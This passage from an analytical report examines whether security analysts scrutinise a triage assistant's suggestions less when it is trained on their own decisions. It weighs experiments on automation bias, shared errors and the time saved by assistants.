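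The laboratory results are only partial evidence of carelessness. Skitka's students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five and could see the correct reading at a glance, so they can't have relied on the aid because they believed it hardly ever failed. But they were taking part for course credit, and missing a gauge had little consequence for them. The pilots' behaviour is harder to excuse, because they judged afterwards that one message was not enough to establish that there was a fire, although the stakes in a simulator were also lower than in a real fire.

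### Recent trials with physicians

Physicians who consult a language model are more like security analysts than students watching gauges are, because they read a case, decide which evidence matters, and commit to a verdict. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of such physicians, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

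The trial's researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

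Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 28 points.

This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm even when physicians have had training and can ignore it, but weaker evidence of lost scrutiny. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice misleading the other. Errors in half the cases are also far more frequent than an analyst would see, and might have made an alert physician more suspicious.

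In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these effects by having physicians answer first without help. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from an assistant called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

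In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of those decisions, which count as copying errors. In another 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, though not necessarily the same. Physicians also kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where CORA could have corrected them. Disuse (rejecting correct advice) therefore led to more wrong answers than misuse (following wrong advice), although in triage a single case of misuse could do much more harm than a case of disuse.

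Physicians made most of the copying errors when the cited evidence looked convincing. They abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the study didn't randomize which questions had convincing sources, so the questions may have differed in other ways. But the physicians had read and rated the evidence, so skipping the check doesn't explain the errors. An assistant that shows plausible evidence for a wrong closure might mislead even an analyst who checks conscientiously.

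In other trials, too, researchers found that an assistant can help on average but mislead when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises several of these trials. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

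Outside medicine, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. The effect of effort fits the cost-benefit view, which predicts that people check less when checking takes more effort. It also suggests a risk in triage software that lets analysts accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written justification to reject it. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so no single figure from these studies will hold for a SOC.

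### What to expect from any triage assistant

These experiments suggest that analysts will miss more of an assistant's errors when its reliability is steady, when they are busy, and when real attacks are rare. All three conditions are common in SOCs. A good assistant usually gives sensible suggestions, and developers work to make it more consistent. Analysts also have a queue to clear, which competes for their attention as the steering and fuel tasks did in the 1993 experiment.

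Analysts find it hard to learn from the assistant's mistakes because real attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack and an analyst handles 48 alerts a shift, the analyst will see a real attack about once in 208 shifts, or roughly once a working year. If the assistant wrongly suggests closing one attack in ten, the analyst will see that mistake about once a decade, and may never find out that the suggestion was wrong. Filtering raises the proportion of attacks in many queues, but the analyst will still see long runs of correct suggestions.

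No experiment described here tested failures anywhere near that rare. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 events in 100, and the Pakistani trial planted errors in half the cases. Scrutiny probably falls further when failures are rarer, but we can't tell from these results by how much. Some of that fall would be reasonable.

None of these pressures depends on whose decisions trained the assistant. If a SOC replaced an erratic assistant trained on outcomes with a steadier one trained on its analysts' decisions, the analysts might catch a smaller share of the new assistant's errors simply because it was steadier.

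## The case that familiar suggestions get less scrutiny

Busy analysts will check any reliable assistant less, and the argument is that training one to imitate them makes this worse. Analysts rarely find out how accurate an assistant is, so they judge it partly by how often it agrees with them. Such an assistant agrees often by design. Analysts therefore trust it more than its accuracy warrants and check it less. And when the analyst and the assistant make the same mistake about an alert, no disagreement prompts the analyst to look again.

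Researchers have tested parts of this argument with dot-counting tasks, speed-dating predictions, trivia and medical cases. None of the experiments below used security alerts or an assistant trained on the participants' own past decisions, so applying their results to triage requires some inference.

### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Judging an adviser by agreement is sensible when the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to one's own. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, an analyst is right a fraction *a* of the time, and an adviser is right a fraction *b* of the time. They will agree on a fraction

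*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

of alerts, which covers the cases where both are right and those where both are wrong. An analyst who is right 97% of the time would agree with an equally good adviser on about 94% of alerts, but with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on only about 78%. The analyst can tell which adviser is better without ever learning the right answers.

This method fails when the adviser shares the analyst's mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how people respond in that situation. Participants judged which of two boxes, shown for about a sixth of a second, contained more dots. They gave an answer, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and answered again. Two of the four advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant on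 about 80% of trials and the other on about 60%. The inaccurate, high-agreement adviser agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made people less confident.

The 23 participants who never learned the right answers gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accurate advisers still shifted participants' confidence more than inaccurate ones did, although agreement had a larger effect.

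Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar pattern with software. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again, and showed them a model's prediction after each first answer. For the first 20 cases, participants saw one of three versions of the model, which were all right 70% of the time but matched the most common human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of cases. Everyone then received the same advice on ten more cases, chosen because people felt unsure about them. When the model contradicted them, participants who had seen the most agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least. They also accepted more of its wrong predictions.

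This is the best-tested part of the argument, but in both experiments people answered before they saw any advice. A triage assistant can display its suggestion as soon as the alert opens, before the analyst has formed a view to compare it with. The analyst may still recognise the suggestion as what they would have done, which may build trust in the same way, but neither experiment tested this.

### Why an imitator agrees so often

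Suppose an analyst working alone would be wrong on 30 of 1,000 alerts, and two assistants would each be wrong on 30 as well. The outcome-trained assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's. The imitation-trained assistant learned from the analyst's decisions and shares 25 of the analyst's mistakes.

| Assistant | Wrong suggestions | Agreement with the analyst | Wrong suggestions that match the analyst's view | Wrong suggestions that contradict it |
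|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 30 | 94% | about 1 | about 29 |
| Imitation-trained | 30 | 99% | 25 | 5 |

An analyst who judged the two assistants by how often they agreed with her would think the imitation-trained one was better, though they are equally accurate. Because she trusted it more, she might accept the five wrong suggestions that contradict her own judgment, and so make copying errors. The other 25 are shared errors, so she would have no disagreement to resolve.

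The gap between real assistants may be smaller. Attacks are so rare in a raw queue that any decent assistant will agree with the analyst nearly all the time. Imitation can increase agreement substantially only on the ambiguous alerts that remain after filtering. Even there, imitation is imperfect. AACT's predictions matched what analysts did on roughly 85% of its test alerts, based on the precision, recall and share of investigated alerts that Sophos reported.

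The effect should also vary between analysts. An assistant trained on the whole team's decisions will often agree with a typical analyst and disagree with an unusual one, such as Sam, who closes alerts that colleagues would investigate. Typical analysts are therefore the most likely to trust it more than it deserves. An assistant trained on each analyst's own decisions would agree with all of them equally well.

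*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment that comes close to comparing the two kinds of assistant. People agreed more with an AI system that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that didn't. This result is expected if the argument is right, but it also has a simpler possible explanation. People who make the same mistakes as an AI will agree with it more often, even if they check everything it suggests.

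### From trust to accepted mistakes

Greater trust seems to go with accepting more mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of 30 cases, seeing an AI's diagnosis after making their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

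The researchers did not assign levels of trust at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. A doctor who found the cases hard might both trust the AI more and give up their own answers more readily. These doctors also got feedback after every case, so they had a chance to correct misplaced trust. Analysts seldom have that chance, so their trust could stay too high for longer.

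Some analysts may be less likely than others to grow wary of an assistant when they disagree with it. In another of Lu and Yin's experiments, participants who had confidently disagreed with the model relied on it less afterwards, but only if they had also felt confident in the cases where they agreed with it. If they had felt unsure in those cases, confident disagreement made no detectable difference. A junior analyst who feels unsure about most alerts might therefore keep relying on an assistant after it has suggested something that looks plainly wrong.

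An assistant that seems familiar may affect people's decisions even if they don't trust it more. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 investors to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings towards the AI's. These participants reported feeling more influenced by the AI, but did not rate it as detectably more trustworthy or correct.

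The AI in that experiment adapted its arguments to each participant and did not imitate their past decisions. No ranking was objectively right, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted more mistakes. It does suggest that a SOC could miss a change in its analysts' behaviour if it only asked them how much they trusted the assistant. Matching the AI's speaking style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings, which gives little reason to worry about an assistant that only writes like the analyst using it.

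### When the suggestion confirms a mistake

The remaining claim is that people scrutinize advice less when it matches what they already think. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) records how 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI systems in a trivia tournament. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

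Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, so the AIs' help was valuable overall. By the researchers' count, teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one, but they missed 64.5% when one of the AIs had confirmed their wrong answer. They apparently gave the confirmation more weight than the correct answer shown on the screen at the same time.

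Part of that increase may come from the questions, since a question that fools both a team and an AI probably has an unusually tempting wrong answer. But the players had one advantage over analysts doing triage, which was a second AI that could contradict the first. An analyst whose only assistant repeats their mistake sees no contradiction unless they look for one.

Studies of medical experts fit this account. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts ended up closer to the AI when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgment that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up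 two-thirds of all errors.

Showing that the AI caused any of this is harder. A pathologist whose first estimate was close to the AI's would probably have given a similar estimate again without help, and most physicians who are wrong on their own will stay wrong if nobody interrupts them. To show lost scrutiny, a study would have to find that people whose answers the AI confirmed corrected fewer of their mistakes than people who took a second look unaided; otherwise, the AI may only have failed to help.

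There is better evidence that agreement makes people more confident and that disagreement slows them down. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions before and after seeing advice from a panel of AIs. On a task about income, their average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the panel was unanimous and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when it was split. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites earlier research in which advice close to people's own estimates raised their confidence even when it barely changed the estimates. It also cites a study in which people took longer to make each decision when a colleague's second opinion often contradicted an AI's recommendation.

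An analyst who feels surer about closing an alert and decides faster will probably open fewer logs. This is an inference, because these studies measured confidence and time but not the evidence people consulted.

Rosbach and colleagues found that experts working against a timer relied on the AI more in general, and that its agreement with their earlier mistakes made less difference. They had expected time pressure to increase the influence of confirming advice. If analysts react the same way, an assistant's imitation of their past decisions would matter least in the busiest SOCs, where people rely on any assistant's suggestions.

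### Advice that fits existing beliefs

An analyst may also follow a suggestion because it fits a general belief, such as "the sales team is always travelling". People adopt an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes, which researchers call selective adherence. According to *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), the experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that introduced the idea found no general tendency to defer to the algorithm. But participants relied on its negative assessments significantly more when these concerned people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

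Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach then asked 260 people to choose job applicants using scores that appeared to come from an algorithm. Some participants received scores biased against one ethnic group. About 60% of them did not report the bias even when the researchers asked about it directly, and participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss it.

However, participants who saw the biased scores, as a group, changed them more often than other participants changed the unbiased ones. They evidently saw that something was wrong with individual scores, even when they could not name the pattern. So shared beliefs made an error harder for some people to recognise, but did not make the whole group careless.

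In triage, the equivalent of an attitude towards applicants might be a belief that a certain detector is useless or that alerts from a certain office never matter. An assistant trained on the team's decisions will learn to suggest closing those alerts, and the analysts who hold the belief most strongly are the least likely to question the suggestion. An assistant trained on outcomes could also suggest closing them, since most alerts are harmless, but it would be less likely to reproduce the belief where the outcomes contradicted it.

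Expertise may not protect analysts from giving familiar suggestions too little scrutiny. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists favoured AI output that reflected their own judgment. Those who rated their expertise more highly were more sceptical of suggestions that diverged from their judgment. Such scepticism could protect a senior analyst from copying an assistant's errors, but not from errors the analyst would also make.

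### Whose decision the screen shows

People may check a suggestion differently depending on whose decision they think it is. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. The 237 online participants solved five logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given an answer they had not given, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

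When the researchers explained the swap afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among those who had not noticed, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported a right one (41%), so they were more discerning as well as more critical.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave quick, intuitive answers, then wrote an argument for each answer and could revise it. On one problem, participants changed only 17% of their wrong answers at this stage and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then presented participants' own arguments on that problem as somebody else's, and 46% said they had noticed. Of the rest, 58% rejected their own argument. The rate was 69% among those whose answer was wrong and 43% among those whose answer was right. The share of people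 in this group with the right answer rose from 43% to 64% after they judged the argument as somebody else's.

This result complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate about imitation, because the way a suggestion is labelled may affect how carefully analysts check it. If the assistant displays "your usual decision: close, employee travelling", analysts may check it as lightly as people check their own reasons. If the same words are presented as a machine's verdict, analysts may examine them as they would a stranger's argument and catch more mistakes. If so, a SOC could undo some of the harm by changing how the assistant labels its suggestions.

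But as well as changing the label, the swap led participants to believe they had given a different answer, so they were reading an argument for a conclusion they thought they had rejected. Trouche and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people evaluate an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, even if someone else wrote it. An analyst who already thinks the employee is travelling agrees with the machine's conclusion, so a new label may not make them read the reasons more closely.

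There are other reasons to doubt that labels have a large effect. The rejection rates come from people who missed the swap, and they had been right less often than those who noticed it. *What's the Difference?* also cites a study in which people who heeded advice used it in much the same way whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a peer. Real triage screens may not have a clear label, since AACT shows a machine's score and justifies it with colleagues' past decisions.

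### What feedback would change

People are most swayed by a model's agreement with them when they have little other evidence of its accuracy. Lu and Yin repeated their speed-dating experiment with 466 new participants, and told them after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Participants then relied on the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect. If analysts respond the same way, giving them one reliable accuracy figure could remove much of their unearned trust.

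Pescetelli and Yeung's results are less encouraging. Another 23 of their participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. An adviser's accuracy became the main influence on how much they trusted that adviser, but they still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more. The group was small and the task was very different, so the two experiments don't show how much feedback would be enough.

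Analysts generally have neither kind of feedback, and the easiest "accuracy" figure for a SOC to display is how often the assistant agrees with analysts' verdicts. For the two equally accurate assistants in the example, that figure would be 99% for the imitation-trained one and 94% for the other, which would reinforce the analyst's mistaken impression. The SOC could avoid this problem by measuring accuracy on staged attacks, where it knows the right answers.

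## The case that scrutiny holds up or improves

An assistant that imitates analysts might also make them more careful. People often overlook a habit in their own decisions but recognise it in a machine's, so the assistant could expose mistakes that analysts would otherwise repeat. Separately, an assistant that handles routine alerts could leave analysts more time for the difficult ones. Good experiments support the claim about habits, though they used a very different task. The claim about time rests mostly on the assumption that SOCs use the hours they save for difficult alerts.

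### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) describes the first. Participants saw fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a distinctively African American or white name for the host, and rated how likely they were to rent each one. The researchers then told participants how a host's race can bias such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was, on a scale from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced the set.

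Some participants saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Others saw their own ratings but believed that an algorithm or another person had made them, and another group saw the ratings of a real algorithm based on their preferences. Participants saw more bias when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. The researchers found the same pattern for gender, age and attractiveness, and when participants rated Lyft drivers.

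The difference remained when the researchers offered a cash bonus for matching the judgment of another participant who had seen the same decisions, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. This suggests that the difference wasn't due to participants' reluctance to admit to a bias they could see. General suspicion of machines doesn't explain the result either, because participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm's.

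In the comparison closest to the triage question, participants saw as much bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions as in algorithms trained on other participants' decisions. If resemblance made people less critical, they should have seen less bias in the algorithms trained on their own decisions. The result therefore counts against the idea that analysts would scrutinize an assistant trained on their own decisions less than one trained on their team's. Participants didn't see more bias in those algorithms either, so the result suggests that scrutiny holds up, not that it improves. Both kinds of algorithm were trained on people's decisions, so the comparison can't show how participants would have judged one trained on outcomes.

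Part of the explanation is the "bias blind spot", the tendency to recognise bias more easily in others than in oneself. People who judge their own ratings can recall what they were thinking, and if they don't remember thinking about race, they conclude that race played no part. When they judge an algorithm, they have only its ratings to go on, and the bias is visible there. As this explanation predicts, the participants most prone to the blind spot were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. People may also find it less threatening to criticise an algorithm than themselves.

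In the final experiment, the researchers showed participants their own ratings and let them make changes. They attributed the ratings either to the participant or to an algorithm trained on the participant's decisions. People made more corrections when they thought the ratings were the algorithm's, which made the corrected ratings less biased. Trouche and colleagues' participants were also more critical of their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them.

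### From noticing a habit to catching a wrong closure

Suppose an assistant trained on Sam's decisions suggests closing every alert about an unfamiliar sign-in from the finance department. Sam remembers having a reason for closing each past alert. But after looking through a month of the assistant's suggestions, Sam might realise that none of them depended on whether the device was registered. The Airbnb experiments make that kind of recognition plausible.

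Catching the Lisbon intruder is a different task, because Sam sees one suggestion, "close: employee travelling", which looks reasonable and reveals no pattern. Morewedge makes a similar point in Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), where he says that someone's taste in films is easier to see in Netflix's recommendations than in the films they watched on a particular night.

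An analyst who knows about a habit can still use it to choose which alerts to check. If the assistant suggests 200 closures in a month and 20 of them involve unregistered devices, checking those 20 for two minutes each takes 40 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for all 200. Sam would probably catch the Lisbon intruder that way if the intruder was using an unregistered device. But Sam would first have to notice the habit and then turn it into a rule about which alerts to open.

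The researchers helped participants notice the bias by telling them which one to look for. In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people had to discover the bias themselves, and most did not report it. SOCs are closer to the second case, since they usually don't know in advance which of their habits is dangerous.

Analysts may also find their triage habits too reasonable to question. Participants in Celiktutan and colleagues' study thought race influenced the algorithm more than it influenced them, but they saw no such difference for relevant information such as star ratings. Closing alerts from a noisy detector is more like relying on star ratings than like discriminating by race, because the habit is usually right and nobody is ashamed of it. An analyst could recognise the habit in the assistant's suggestions and approve of it.

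The experiments had no alert queue and no rare attack to find. Time pressure can affect both the decisions an assistant learns from and the analyst's review of its suggestions. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) note that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, algorithms also inherit more bias when they learn from more automatic behaviour. If triage is similar, an assistant trained on hurried decisions to close alerts would reproduce analysts' judgment at its worst. An analyst with time to review its suggestions might find a lot to correct, but one with 40 more alerts to clear would be under the same time pressure that led to the bad decisions.

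People can also misjudge how much an algorithm has affected them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

### What happens to the time an assistant saves

Assistants could improve scrutiny by saving time for analysts, who have too much to do. According to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), studies and surveys of practitioners consistently report more alerts than people can triage, which leads to backlogs, delayed investigations and missed incidents. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) links this to working memory, which holds about four items at once. Beyond that limit, people's thinking breaks down instead of just slowing. If overloaded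 analysts mislabel more alerts, removing routine ones should help them with the rest. Turcotte and colleagues expect AACT to let analysts focus on the most severe or ambiguous threats.

A shorter queue also contains a higher proportion of real attacks, which may make them easier to recognise. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated alarms. One group trained on a set in which 52% of the alarms were real threats, and the other on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more threats caught more of the threats in this set and raised fewer false alarms.

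At the cautious setting, which closes about a third of alerts, AACT would raise the share worth investigating in Sophos's queue from 34% to about 51%. That 17-point rise is less than half the 40-point gap between Dutt and colleagues' two training groups. The benefit would be much smaller in a raw queue where one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, because removing 61% of those alerts without losing any attacks would raise the rate only to about one in 3,900.

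These gains come from closing alerts automatically. If the assistant only suggests closures, the queue stays just as long, because analysts still have to confirm each one. Much of the time they save then comes from not checking the suggestions, so any extra care they give hard alerts is taken from alerts that look easy, such as the Lisbon sign-in.

When an assistant closes easy alerts automatically, analysts gain time for hard ones only if the SOC lets them keep the time saved. Suppose an analyst has 480 minutes for 48 alerts, and 29 of those are easy and take four minutes each. That leaves about 19 minutes for each of the 19 hard ones. If the assistant closes the easy alerts and the SOC adds no other work, the analyst has about 25 minutes for each hard one.

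| Arrangement | Alerts the analyst handles | Time per hard alert |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 29 easy, 19 hard | 19 minutes |
| Assistant, with no alerts added | 19 hard | 25 minutes |
| Assistant, with the queue refilled to 48 | 48 hard | 10 minutes |

If the SOC adds more than about six hard alerts to the shift, the analyst has less time for each hard alert than before the SOC introduced the assistant. A manager who kept the old quota of 48 alerts might think the workload hadn't changed, but it would have grown, because the easy alerts took less time and left more for the hard ones.

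Other alerts will probably take up the time that an assistant saves. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a 2023 industry report in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. If an assistant doubled the number such a team could handle, about a third would still be untouched, and the team would have no time for extra checking. Companies that monitor other organisations also have a commercial reason to take on more customers, and will probably use some of the saved time to do so. Turcotte and colleagues describe analysts' efficiency as crucial for scaling across clients.

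Clearing the backlog may still be the best use of that time. Opening an unread alert could prevent more harm than rechecking one that someone has already read, so a SOC might miss fewer attacks overall even if its analysts don't check the assistant any more carefully.

Evidence from other kinds of work gives little reason to assume that people put the time they save back into their work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less time on average, though about half reported almost no change. Those who saved more time did not tend to increase their output more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the saved time mainly as leisure during the working day. They asked about the volume of work, not its quality,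 so the survey can't show whether anyone checked more carefully.

Suh and Oh attribute this partly to fixed quotas, which let people stop once they have done the required amount. A SOC's queue keeps growing however much work analysts finish, so analysts may get less of that leisure. Any leisure they do get might help, because a rested analyst may notice more.

It also matters when the assistant saves analysts time. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* argues that the most consequential failures come from sudden surges in alerts, not ordinary volumes. An hour saved on a quiet morning doesn't help during a surge that evening, unless the assistant also handles much of the surge. Turcotte and colleagues found that spikes at Sophos often came from duplicate alerts or misconfigured rules. An assistant could close many of these alerts without help, so it could sometimes handle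 much of a surge.

An equally accurate assistant trained on outcomes could free just as much time, so this is an argument for assistants in general, not for imitation in particular. Imitation is more practical because past decisions are easier to collect than outcomes. Imitation also works best on alerts that analysts treat consistently, so it would tend to remove those from the queue and leave the ones analysts disagree about, where extra time is probably most useful.

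### Precedent offered as an explanation

An assistant that learns from past decisions can explain itself in terms any analyst understands. AACT's reasons mostly amount to "analysts investigated many similar alerts" or "analysts closed most of them", which Turcotte and colleagues consider easy to interpret. Analysts who know their colleagues and their network may be able to tell when such a precedent doesn't apply. If the team closed 38 of 40 sign-in alerts in a week when the company was handing out new phones, those closures are weak evidence that a sign-in a month later is harmless.

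Local knowledge of this kind seems to matter. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* also describes a study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, who found that knowing the particular network improved people's decisions about simulated alerts more than general expertise did. But Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that analysts at companies like Sophos often lack that knowledge, because they switch between many customers' networks every day and may not know how each business works.

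Analysts also need to know how AACT decides which alerts are similar. It groups them by the detector and rule that produced them, or by title when an outside tool doesn't supply enough detail. If AACT grouped the Lisbon alert by title, the precedents would include every other alert called "Unfamiliar sign-in properties", even those from employees who had merely bought a new laptop.

Even well-chosen precedents provide only a starting estimate, which the analyst should then update using evidence about the alert. Suppose 5% of similar alerts turned out to be attacks, or odds of 1 to 19. The analyst opens the employee's calendar and finds a full day of meetings in Leeds. If such a schedule is 20 times as likely when someone has stolen the password as when the sign-in is harmless, the odds become 20 to 19, or a 51% chance of an attack. An analyst who relied on the precedents alone would have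 closed the alert, even though the precedents were accurate.

A count of past closures may mislead analysts less than a persuasive argument would. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up correct answers mostly when the evidence cited for a wrong one looked convincing. A count of past closures doesn't look like evidence about where the employee was that evening, so a conscientious analyst can see what still needs checking. It is uncertain whether analysts with a full queue would check it.

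Precedent is least useful against new kinds of attack, and Wei and colleagues warn that purely statistical models can be brittle when patterns are unfamiliar. An assistant could help by showing analysts when it has no good precedent. AACT gives an unknown address a share of 0, which doesn't show that precedent is missing. DeepCase, an earlier system, leaves an alert unscored when it lacks confidence or finds no past group close enough. When Turcotte and colleagues compared the two systems on simulated alerts, DeepCase left an average of 8,558 alerts unscored per test, and about 75% of them were attacks. The proportion could be very different in a real SOC, but "no similar alerts found" would give an analyst a clear reason to investigate.

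A SOC could also show analysts evidence instead of precedents. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a study in a working SOC that recommends showing analysts evidence rather than recommendations. For the Lisbon alert, the screen would show the calendar entry and the device record instead of "38 of 40 similar alerts closed".

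## The case that shared mistakes matter more than lost attention

The arguments so far are about how carefully analysts check an assistant's suggestions. The third view holds that this matters less than whether analysts share the assistant's mistakes, because an analyst who would have made the same mistake alone won't catch it even by checking carefully.

Suppose the finance employee really is on a trip to Lisbon, and an intruder who has seen the plans in a colleague's stolen email signs in to the employee's account from there that week. The analysts at this SOC always accept a matching calendar entry as proof of travel, and an assistant trained on their decisions suggests closing the alert. The analyst finds the trip in the calendar and closes the alert, which leaves the intruder in the account even though she checked as carefully as she would have without the assistant.

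### How much a careful check can recover

Let *a* be the share of real attacks that the assistant wrongly suggests closing, and *s* the share of its "harmless" suggestions that analysts check carefully. They accept the rest. Let *m* be the chance that an analyst who carefully checks a wrong suggestion repeats the mistake. SOCs then miss an attack when the assistant misses it and either nobody checks (1 − *s*) or somebody checks and makes the same mistake (*sm*). The share of attacks missed is

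*a*((1 − *s*) + *sm*) = *a*(1 − *s*(1 − *m*))

The value of *m* depends on how closely the analyst's mistakes match the assistant's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges err together. If the analyst and the assistant each miss the same share *a* of attacks, it implies

*m* = *a* + *ρ*(1 − *a*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When *a* is 0.10, unrelated errors give an *m* of 0.10. For an imitation-trained assistant, suppose the correlation is 0.6, which gives an *m* of 0.64. That correlation is an assumption, not a measurement.

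Out of 1,000 attacks, each assistant wrongly suggests closing 100. The number that get through depends on how many suggestions analysts check:

| Assistant | *m* | Missed if analysts check all | Missed if they check half | Missed if they check none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the analyst's | 0.10 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Imitation-trained | 0.64 | 64 | 82 | 100 |

When analysts check half of the suggestions instead of all of them, 45 more attacks get through with the first assistant but only 18 more with the imitator. The increase is smaller with the imitator because analysts catch fewer of its mistakes even when they check everything. Even so, analysts who check all of the imitator's suggestions miss more attacks (64) than analysts who check half of the first assistant's (55).

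The argument therefore depends heavily on the correlation. With these miss rates, if the correlation is above about 0.44, shared mistakes account for most missed attacks, however little analysts check. If it is below about 0.26, analysts who check half the suggestions miss more attacks through lost attention than through shared mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that analysts investigate every attack the assistant flags, but they will sometimes overrule a correct warning. If they overruled half the correct warnings on alerts they would have closed without the assistant, they would miss another 45 attacks with the first assistant and another 18 with the imitator. An assistant with different blind spots is therefore useful only if analysts trust warnings that contradict their own judgment.

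### Where scrutiny still matters

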